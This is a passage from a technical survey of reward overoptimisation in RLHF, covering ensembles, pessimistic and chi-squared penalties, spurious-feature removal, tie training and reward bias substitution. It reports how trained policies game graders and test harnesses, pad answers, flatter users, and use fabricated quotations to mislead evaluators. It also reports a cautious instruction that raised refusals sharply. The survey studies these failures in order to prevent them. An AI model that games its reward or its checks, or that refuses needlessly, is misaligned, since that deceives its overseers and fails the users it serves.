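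AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, makes a similar correction for length. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that their training method raised the ordinary win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points and the length-controlled rate by 2.9 to 6.1 points. Length seems to explain part of the gain, though probably not most of it.

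Such corrections are evidence that style and quality are partly separable, but they do not determine how much style should count. Longer answers may win because they are more complete, in which case γ includes some real quality and the correction removes too much. A correction for length or formatting also cannot account for factual errors that voters never noticed.

Users' tastes are also a weaker justification for rewarding confidence and agreement than for rewarding layout. A confident tone or agreement with the reader's beliefs suggests that an answer is reliable, whereas a heading doesn't. If the answer is unreliable, the reader's preference depends on a mistake that checking would correct.

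### Rewards that check the facts

Replacing approval with a check on correctness removes the incentive to persuade the labeller, as Wen and colleagues' control shows. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, so tone earns no extra credit. A more recent study by Viswanathan and colleagues used a learned reward model, ArmoRM, instead. Their model solved 47.2% of problems on the MATH benchmark before training. After training at β = 0.01, accuracy averaged 19.1% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Clustering the scores raised the average to 38.0%, which was still below the starting model.

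A check protects only against the errors it tests for. In the programming study, rewarding success on the two simplest tests produced programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. In the question-answering task, even the true reward checked only the chosen option, so a correct choice supported by a fabricated quotation would receive the full reward. Reflection's program for checking instructions had the same weakness. Lambert sees the same problem in current reinforcement learning on verifiable and agentic tasks, where models exploit graders and test harnesses.

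Checking final answers can also encourage guessing. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.1, so training favours guessing over admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs c, answering pays only when the probability p of being right satisfies

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

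The threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. A suitable penalty can therefore reward a model for detecting when its answers are unreliable.

A long answer has no single result to compare with a key, but a factuality reward can split it into claims, check each against reliable sources and reward the share that the sources support. Optimising for this share would favour saying very little, because an answer with one safe claim scores 100%, while one with 19 correct claims out of 20 scores 95%. Hosking and colleagues' cautious instruction illustrates the danger. It lowered the factual error rate but raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. If the reward is the number of supported claims instead, a policy can pad its answers with trivial facts.

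For most open-ended questions, another language model would have to extract the claims and judge the evidence, and that model is also a proxy. If it relies on the evidence quoted in the answer, fabricated quotations can mislead it as they misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. It is harder to mislead if it consults the original sources, but this requires the same checking that labellers had no time to do.

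## Penalising uncertainty: ensembles, pessimism and other divergences

Maximising a fitted score favours responses that the score overrates. Chance errors are largest where the comparisons contain the least information, so lowering scores there would make optimisation safer. Pessimism does this by valuing a response or a policy at a low estimate of its reward instead of the best estimate.

### A pessimistic estimate for linear rewards

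Zhu and colleagues showed how to do this when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their estimator has four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, as usual.
2. Collect every weight vector θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ_D ≤ c. The radius c is Zhu and colleagues' bound on the parameter error, so the set contains the true weights with high probability.
3. Value each policy using the least favourable weights in the set. For a policy with displacement u from the reference policy, this gives a predicted gain of θ̂ᵀu − c‖u‖_Σ_D⁻¹.
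4. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

A small constant added to the diagonal of Σ_D keeps its inverse finite in directions without data.

If the set contains the true weights, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true gain, so the estimator cannot overestimate the policy it chooses. Loss can then come only from underestimating the best policy π*, and it is at most 2c‖u*‖_Σ_D⁻¹, where u* is the displacement of π*. Because this bound depends on the displacement of π* alone, single-policy coverage is enough.

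Zhu and colleagues' example with four responses shows the effect. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, training limits each weight to 2, and response 2 has won its only comparison with response 3. The learned weight is then 2 for feature 1, with a standard error of about 2, and 0.1 for feature 2, with a standard error of 0.02. The table gives scores relative to response 3 and uses a margin of two standard errors.

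| Response | Fitted score | Margin | Pessimistic score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.0 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

Plain maximisation selects response 1, while the pessimistic estimator selects response 4, which is the best. But the pessimistic estimator would still reject response 2 if it really were two points better than response 3. When every candidate's margin exceeds its predicted gain, the estimator keeps the reference policy and gains nothing.

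### Ensembles of reward models

A deep reward model has no fixed list of features from which to compute an information matrix. Developers can instead train several reward models and treat their disagreement about a response as a measure of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, R_k:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
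- **Minimum:** the lowest of the scores.
- **Variance-penalised:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The last two rules need the reward models' scores to share a zero point. Training on comparisons doesn't set one, so each model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. If one model's scores happened to be 5 points lower than the others', that model would nearly always supply the minimum.

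The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion and, in the main runs, each proxy had 44 million. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one condition, the experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement between annotators.

With best-of-n at up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the single reward models' average with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation with clean or noisy labels, but the mean did with noisy labels. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance-penalised rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering the gold score.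 A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lost a significant part of the improvement.

The ensemble's main drawback in these runs was therefore the extra computation, since five reward models had to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by giving one network three output heads. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, the three-headed model lessened the decline in gold reward that occurred under standard PPO. However, heads on a shared network have more in common than separate networks do, which may limit the errors they can reveal.

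### Why members that share a bias cannot expose it

Write the score that member i gives a response as

R_i = true reward + b + e_i,

where b is an error common to all members and e_i is the member's own. The variance across members depends only on the e_i. If these are independent and normal with standard deviation τ, the minimum of five scores lies on average 1.16τ below the true reward plus b. Suppose every member overrates a flattering answer by 2 points and τ is 0.1. The minimum then still overrates it by about 1.9 points.

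Coste and colleagues used random label noise, which did not consistently bias the ensemble members towards features such as longer answers. Real labellers' habits bias all members in the same direction, so the experiment was a favourable test for ensembles.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimising a policy against one reward model need not improve its score from another trained on the same comparisons. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards outperformed those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both outperformed single reward models. Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

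In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, disagreement among five scorers understated the true spread of their errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean score raised the return for opening a drawer from 504 to 801 when the labels were synthetic. With a person's labels, the drawer opened in one run of ten. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the penalty works when the planner reaches states that the scorers overrate by different amounts, and fails when the scorers all make the same mistake.

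### One formula behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the mean, minimum and variance-penalised rules from a single formula. It treats a response's reward as a distribution p instead of a number. An imagined adversary can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a price of β per nat of KL(Q ‖ p). The lowest achievable sum of the average reward and this price is

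−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

where E_p is the average over p. The adversary reweights p by exp(−r/β), the mirror image of the way π_β reweights the reference policy. When β is large, the adversary can hardly move and the formula gives the mean. As β goes to zero, it gives the minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β). The paper uses the KL penalty coefficient for the adversary's price too, but notes that the two could differ.

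If four reward models in an ensemble score a response at 3 and the fifth scores it at −1, the mean is 2.2 and the minimum is −1.

| β | Exact formula | Variance-penalised, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

With weak optimisation the choice of rule hardly matters. At β = 0.1 the variance-penalised score falls far below every member's score, so the rule would suppress the response too strongly even if the one low score were correct. The paper still recommends this rule for small ensembles because they give too little information about the rest of the distribution. The rule's variance estimate is also rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. The minimum can do worse than the mean when members are few or highly correlated, which the paper attributes to its ignoring every score but one.

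Uncertainty alone does not require a penalty. A policy's average reward is linear in the rewards, so someone who knew each response's true expected reward given the data could maximise that and ignore the variance. This is why the proxy in Aouad and colleagues' construction never causes overoptimisation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also shows that interpreting exp(r/β) as a probability of success, another standard treatment, gives μ + σ²/(2β), which favours uncertain responses. The argument for pessimism is that the fitted mean may be unreliable, especially for responses that optimisation has selected for their high scores.

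### Chi-squared divergence and the transfer of errors

A different approach leaves the scores alone and changes the measure of distance. Let z be the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses drawn from π_ref, of (z − 1)².

Let s be the standard deviation of the proxy's error over the reference policy's responses. The difference between a policy's predicted and true gains is the average of (z − 1) times the error, measured from its mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore gives

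|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ s · √χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

Bakshi and Bose prove that no smaller bound holds for every error with this standard deviation. The corresponding KL bound, s√(2K), requires sub-Gaussian errors with parameter s.

Suppose the proxy overrates a single response by 10 points and is otherwise correct. If the reference policy gives this response once in 1,000 answers, s is 0.32. A new policy gives it once in 10 answers and keeps the other responses in their original proportions. Its KL divergence is 0.37 nats, so the sub-Gaussian formula would limit the error in the predicted gain to 0.27. The actual error is 0.99, which equals the chi-squared bound for a χ² of 9.8.

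Laidlaw and colleagues' bound applies the same idea to a proxy that correlates with the true reward. If the correlation under the reference policy is ρ > 0, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The standardised proxy equals ρ times the standardised true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². The chi-squared bound limits how much the remainder can contribute to the proxy gain.

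For responses A, B and C from the earlier example, ρ is 0.47. At β = 1 the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.033, and it actually rises by 0.035. At β = 0.5 the bound allows a fall of up to 0.185, and the actual fall is 0.169. A developer who knew ρ could certify the β = 1 policy as an improvement, but not the β = 0.5 policy. Knowing ρ requires some independent measurement of true reward.

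### A mixed penalty and its guarantee

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this idea into a small change to DPO, called χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO). Their penalty is β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. The best policy then satisfies

z + log z = (r − a constant for the prompt)/β,

whereas the KL penalty alone gives log z on the left. Replacing log z with z + log z in the DPO loss, and limiting the size of the resulting margins, gives χPO. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation needs, because a chi-squared penalty alone can remove responses entirely.

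If a response would have a ratio of 1 without any error, and the proxy overrates it by 2 points at β = 0.5, the error adds 4 to the right-hand side. The ratio then rises to about 55 under KL, where log z = 4, and to about 3.7 under the mixed penalty, where z + log z = 5. Doubling the error to 4 points raises the ratio to about 2,981 under KL and 7.0 under the mixed penalty. These figures ignore renormalisation. In general, with rewards between 0 and R, the largest ratio grows like exp(R/β) under KL and like 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty.

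For a policy π* that we would like to match, let C be the average of π*/π_ref over the responses of π*, which equals 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref). With n comparisons, χPO falls short of π* by at most about

√(C/n) + βC + 1/(βn),

leaving out factors that depend on the reward range and the size of the policy class. The term βC is the improvement lost to caution, and 1/(βn) is the loss from overoptimisation. The best β makes the total proportional to √(C/n), so only the coverage of π* matters. Since C is unknown in practice, a developer can set β in proportion to 1/√n, which gives the weaker rate C/√n.

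Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt. A safe response has reference probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and all remaining responses have reward 0. For n = 100, there is a 13% chance that the comparisons include neither rare response, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, a KL-regularised policy with β = 0.1 gives the bad rare response 60% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20, compared with 0.255 for the reference policy. With the mixed penalty, the policy gives the bad response 3% of the time and its average true reward is 0.47. Choosing the best β for each penalty narrows the gap, with averages of 0.42 for KL and 0.48 for the mixed penalty.

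An experiment on summarising Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4o as judge, compared win rates at the end of training.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise of three runs. χPO better tolerates weak regularisation and long training, though it also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. At the same β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy, so the two methods were not optimising equally strongly. A comparison at equal KL would show whether χPO moves in a better direction or just moves less. Bakshi and Bose made roughly that comparison with their planner, and found that chi-squared weights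 helped mainly by moving less.

The guarantee also assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy. Without this assumption, Rashidinejad and Tian's examples of both types of reward hacking also apply to χPO, at β up to 1/3 for Type I and up to 1 for Type II. Their method, POWER-DL, replaces the divergence penalty with a weighted entropy term and an adversarially chosen reward. It also adjusts the labels of untrustworthy pairs during training until those pairs stop changing the policy, which addresses the Type II failures that pessimism does not prevent. Its largest gains over DPO were 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended answers.

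### Two cheaper devices

Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding a supervised loss to DPO can act as pessimism. In their setup, an adversary picks the reward function, with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly, and reward is measured relative to a set of baseline responses. For a given reward r, the best KL-regularised policy π_r achieves a KL-penalised objective of β log Z(x), and r equals β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x), as in DPO. Subtracting the baseline's average reward therefore leaves −β times the baseline average of log(π_r/π_ref). The adversary lowers this quantity by choosing a reward whose optimal policy makes the baseline responses more probable. Its full objective is the DPO loss plus an ordinary supervised loss on those responses, which in practice are the preferred ones in the dataset.

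The extra term needs no second model, but it keeps the policy close to answers already in the data, which may limit improvement beyond them. Its theory is also weaker than χPO's. Huang and colleagues point out that the method's guarantees require a convexity property that language models lack, and prove that without this property it can fail even when the data cover a good policy.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, limit extreme scores while training the reward model. They trace its poor generalisation to excessive variation in the size of the network's final internal representations, from which it computes the scores. Their batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation penalises training batches whose scores do not sum to zero. A lone outlier shifts the sum and incurs a penalty, though extreme scores that cancel out, such as 100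 and −100, do not.

Hong and colleagues used the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, responses became 40% shorter and the win rate rose by 7%. Caution did not reduce measured performance there, though the judge was another language model.

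### Errors that the data support

Pessimistic estimates and ensembles penalise rewards that the comparisons leave uncertain, but they do not detect a spurious feature that the comparisons consistently reward. In the noisy-quality example, the best prediction gave style a weight of 0.29. If a large dataset reduces the standard error to 0.002, subtracting two standard errors lowers the weight only to 0.28. Ensemble members trained on the same data would all learn nearly the same weight, so the ensemble would show little uncertainty about it.

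The chi-squared penalty depends on distance from the reference policy, so it slows the growth of real improvements that the data support as well as spurious features that the proxy rewards equally. Suppose again that 5% of the reference policy's answers open with "Great question!", and that nothing else affects the score. Raising that share to 99% takes a bonus of about 7.5β under KL and 27β under the mixed penalty. At β = 0.005, the larger bonus is still only 0.14 points, which corresponds to a labeller preferring the phrase 53% of the time.

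New comparisons can reveal a confident error, as long as whoever makes them does not share the error. Bakshi and Bose used 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals to estimate their scorers' errors, then used the estimate to set the strength of a chi-squared penalty. With rankings based on true return, the planner kept 94% and 86% of the starting policy's return on two tasks, compared with 68% and 32% for aggressive search with the same scorers. On a third task, aggressive search helped, and the more cautious penalised planner lost some of that benefit.

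They then replaced the true rankings with human ones. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the proposals, the planner relied on the scorer and opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, it hardly searched and succeeded in all 10. Shared bias may not explain the whole difference, because both people had called about 70% of the pairs ties. With the first person's rankings corrected for ties, the planner also succeeded in all 10 runs.

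## Removing spurious features from the reward

Methods that penalise uncertainty leave a spurious weight in place if the comparisons consistently support it. A developer who suspects that the reward favours a spurious feature can try to remove its effect directly, either by separating the feature from quality inside the reward model or by adding training pairs that break its correlation with the labels.

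### Separating a feature inside the reward model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ODIN, an early method for removing spurious features from the reward, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. ODIN splits the reward into a quality component and a length component, so that a developer can train the policy on quality alone. The preference comparisons determine only the sum of the two components, so the split needs an extra condition, such as requiring the quality component to be uncorrelated with length.

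This condition reduces the gain in quality when good answers really are longer. In the Gaussian model of amplification, when style and quality had a correlation of 0.5, penalising style at half the weight of quality kept style unchanged. If length replaces style in that model, the penalised score has no correlation with length, but at equal KL, optimising it raises quality only 87% as much as optimising quality itself.

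*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) presents PRISM, a method that handles several spurious features together. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates attributes such as sycophancy. PRISM modifies the usual loss to penalise the squared correlation between the reward and each feature within a batch. It also requires a slightly larger reward margin for pairs whose two responses have similar features, since those features cannot explain why one response won.

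On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, PRISM chose correctly 87.8% of the time, against 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with the same 8-billion-parameter base. On the harder RM-Bench it scored 71.0%, less than a point above the next best model. The attributes GPT-4o rates also include helpfulness and creativity, and removing the reward's correlation with helpfulness would remove real quality too.

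Two newer methods do not require a list of features. Yang and colleagues divide the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. They train a second predictor to infer the preference from the non-causal part, and train the representation to make that prediction fail. They report that the resulting reward is less sensitive to length and sycophancy. The training objective alone does not explain this result. It moves whatever predicts the labels into the causal part, and in a biased dataset that includes length.

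Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead favour answers that reflect the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, and use the reconstruction error to adjust the reward model's loss. In 87.7% of cases, the error was lower for an original answer than for its stylistic rewrite. Adding this signal raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. But safe refusals can look off-topic by this measure, so Lu and colleagues switch the signal off for some pairs. An answer that merely restates the question might also score well, which would give the policy a new feature to exploit.

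### Adding pairs that break the correlation

A developer can also change the reward model's training data. One option is to pad a good answer without improving it and label the original as the better one, which gives pairs much like the counterfactual ones in "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog". These labels always favour the shorter answer, so training on too many of them can make the weight on length negative. The reward model would then penalise length even where it improves the answer.

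Neutral pairs avoid this problem. RRM, by Liu and colleagues, adds pairs in which neither response should win and gives each response a target probability of one half, as Moya and colleagues explain. If the reward model scores the first response m points above the second, the loss on a neutral pair is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m),

which is smallest when m is zero. A developer can create such pairs without naming any feature, for example by taking two answers written for other prompts. Neither answers the current prompt, but they may differ in length, tone and layout. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, RRM scored 84.2% on RewardBench. Its base model was different from PRISM's, so the gap of 3.6 points does not show which method is better.

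### Why randomly labelled ties shrink the spurious weight

Moya and colleagues' remedy is tie training, which uses pairs of equally good responses that differ in style and picks the winner of each pair at random. It needs no change to DPO or to the usual reward-model loss.

Suppose the current reward scores the more stylish response 2 points higher. If the random label favours that response, the training step increases the weight on style with a gradient factor of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12. If the label favours the other response, the step decreases the weight with a factor of σ(2) = 0.88. On average, the pair therefore decreases the weight on style with a factor of 0.38. For any margin m, the average factor is σ(m) − ½, which is zero when the reward scores both responses equally. The pair does not change the weight on quality, because the responses are equal in quality.

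In the linear theory of preference learning, the optimum satisfied Σθ = (2/β)μ. Adding κ ties for every ordinary comparison changes this to

(Σ + κΣ_tie)θ = (2/β)μ.

Σ_tie is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the ties, and its only nonzero entries are for style. Because the ties are labelled at random, their average Δφ is zero, so the right-hand side stays the same. The table applies the formula to the earlier example with biased labellers, where the weights were 0.80 for quality and 0.40 for style.

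| Ties per ordinary comparison | Average squared style difference in ties | Weight on quality | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The weight on quality rises because style no longer accounts for part of the reward for good responses. It approaches 1, the weight it would have if the model could not detect style. Ties between responses that differ greatly in style produce most of this effect.

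The same pattern appeared in Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%. In the hotel experiment, the ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal utility but very different irrelevant details.

| Relation between irrelevant details and utility | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
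|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| None | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The ties were added to the ordinary comparisons, so the second model was also trained on more data. The extra data alone probably does not explain the gain, because the same number of ties with less contrast in the irrelevant details helped less when the correlation was reversed. A single shrinking weight on those details does not fit the results perfectly, since any remaining positive weight should make accuracy lowest under the reversed correlation, but accuracy was lowest when the details were unrelated to utility.

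### Choosing ties by their margin

Training pushes a tie's margin toward zero about 15 times as strongly when the margin is 2 as when it is 0.1, so a few well-chosen ties might replace many random ones. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on the ordinary comparisons and measure the margin it gives each candidate tie. They then keep the ties with the largest absolute margins and train a new model on these and the comparisons together.

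A tie with a large margin is guaranteed to push the weights strongly, but not necessarily in a useful direction. When a tie changes the weights on spurious features, the other weights readjust, and the model can end up relying more on spurious features overall. Calculating this effect exactly requires the curvature of the loss. The paper proves that if the style differences in the ties follow a suitable normal distribution, choosing the ties with the largest margins is, on average and to first order, the best rule among those that use only the margins. In simulations with linear models, 100 ties chosen this way worked as well as about 300 random ones.

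The paper tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. One was a version of the hotel task, and in the other the safer of two responses was always better but usually also contained more emojis during training. With 500 ties, accuracy when the correlation was reversed was 92.1% on hotels with selected ties and 74.6% with random ones, compared with 68.4% and 59.3% on emojis. It took only 300 selected ties on hotels and 500 on emojis to beat 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the size of the whole pool.

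The experimenters made these ties by swapping a hotel's irrelevant details or deleting emojis. If human judges had labelled the pairs as ties instead, a large margin could also mean that one response was better and the judge had missed it. Selecting by margin would then favour the mistaken ties.

### Knowing which responses are equally good

Tie training assumes that a judge can recognise when two responses are equally good, which may be as hard as picking the better one. If the judge overlooks a factual error, a confident wrong answer and a plain correct one can look tied. Random labels for that pair would weaken the reward for accuracy as well as for confidence.

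Defenders of tie training can reply that it tolerates some error, since Moya and colleagues found that near-ties also work. A judge who is slightly biased towards confidence will often pick the confident response when forced to choose between near-equals, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn the bias. Declaring a tie and labelling it at random keeps the judge's slight preference out of the data. The judges of ties can also be more careful than the labellers who supplied the ordinary comparisons. Their ties would then reduce the weight on features that impress only hurried labellers, but not on features that mislead careful ones too.

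Even a judge who recognises equal quality perfectly may not be enough to remove a spurious feature. In the noisy-quality example, the reward model gave a weight of 0.43 to its reading of quality and 0.29 to style. Suppose a developer adds one tie for every three comparisons, using ordinary responses of exactly equal quality. Noise still makes the readings of the two responses differ, so the ties' random labels weaken both weights. In the linear theory, the weights fall to 0.375 and 0.25. Their ratio stays at 3:2, so the effect is the same as raising β.

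If the developer instead rewrites a response's style without changing the quality reading, and makes the style differences three times as large as usual, the weights become 0.48 and 0.06. Ties made by editing can therefore fix a problem that naturally occurring ties do not. Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties systematically at scale as an open problem.

### When one spurious feature replaces another

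A reward that no longer favours one spurious feature may still favour others. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction for one feature moves the policy towards another. They study corrections of a single feature in a general form. Let φ₁, …, φ_K be features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. On the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses used for testing, least squares gives the closest weighted sum of these features to the proxy:

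r = g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K + remainder.

To remove feature i, subtract its term:

r′ = r − g_iφ_i.

Refitting r′ on the same responses gives feature i a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged by construction, so the correction always passes this test. But the optimised policy produces different responses, and a fit on those can give different weights, including a nonzero weight for feature i.

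Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by comparing two policies, one optimised for r and one for r′ at the same β.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-operation | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a further category for corrections whose result depends on which audit distribution the developer used to estimate the weights.

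### Why a fixed test set cannot identify the outcome

Their main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish in general between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every audited response. The proof keeps the rewards and the audit distribution fixed and constructs four reference policies that lead to the four outcomes.

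The Gaussian model gives a simple version of the argument. Optimisation moves the average of the features by Σw/β, where Σ is their covariance under the reference policy. Removing a weight g from length therefore changes the average of any other feature f by

−g · Cov(length, f)/β.

In this example, quality is the true reward and confidence is the other spurious feature. Every feature has variance 1, with g = 0.5 and β = 1.

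| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

These correlations describe the reference policy's responses. Four developers could get identical results when testing the same corrected reward on the same benchmark, then see four different training outcomes because they started from different models. The weight on confidence is the same in every row, but confidence rises in the two middle cases because the old reward for length had been lowering it.

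The theorem proves only that an audit can mislead. If the audited responses come from the reference policy, auditors can measure the covariances, and the formula predicts the outcome in this model. For a real policy, it predicts only the first part of the change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that reward-model benchmarks normally use responses from other sources.

Even when the reference policy is fixed, a test of ranking accuracy can miss a change in the strength of optimisation. Removing a feature usually changes the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 2, for example, leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

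A second theorem shows that the responses of the policies optimised before and after the correction are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those responses determine the change in true reward and in every listed feature. The practical difficulty is measuring the true reward and knowing which features to list.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

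To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They subtracted λ points from the learned reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps per run, at β = 0.02.

As λ rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence also predicted correctness less well, with the probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one falling from 0.72 to 0.65. In runs without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the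 changes.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models favour a confident tone. The result meets their definition of harmful substitution, since true reward fell and another spurious feature rose. It does not show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. With a penalty of 8, shortening an answer by 34 tokens gains 2.7 points, which may also have led the model to omit useful reasoning. The experiment used a fixed penalty instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length, so part of the harm could come from penalising length too strongly.

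Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, although other data suggest that it could. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a preference for short answers would tend to select responses that endorse the poster.

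Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-n. One reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all the AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, but best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses after this correction, and three of those had a stronger length bias than they originally had in either direction. In one case, best-of-n accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The other correction still improved true reward for four of the five reward models.

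In a survey of 30 published works on mitigation, none reported enough evidence to establish a success without substitution. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though two of these failures appeared only in the re-tests. Another 12 reported better policies but did not measure the other spurious features, and the remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true reward. No work measured confidence in the policy's responses. Many of the methods may still have worked as intended, despite the missing measurements.

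### Whether multi-feature methods and ties avoid substitution

Correcting several features together leaves fewer of them for the policy to exploit. Sycophancy would earn a policy less reward under PRISM than under a length penalty alone, because PRISM's training also discourages the reward from tracking sycophancy. But Ye and colleagues measured the reward's correlations with tone and sycophancy only on RM-Bench's fixed responses. For the policies selected or trained with PRISM, they reported win rates and length. Those results are useful evidence of better policies, but they don't show whether confidence or another unmeasured feature increased.

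Ties can weaken features that nobody has named, if those features differ within the tied pairs. A feature that does not differ keeps its influence and may gain more. Suppose that in the ordinary comparisons longer responses always contain proportionally more headings, and that length and headings each have a weight of 0.2. If the ties vary length but not headings, training can fit both the ties and the ordinary comparisons by moving all the weight to headings, which then have a weight of 0.4. Reward bias substitution then occurs inside the reward model, before any policy is optimised.

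The hotel and emoji experiments reversed the training correlation, which is a harder test than measuring accuracy on similar data, but they measured choices between responses the experimenters supplied. A test of substitution would use a reward trained with ties to optimise a policy that writes its own answers, or examine the answers of a policy trained directly with DPO and ties.

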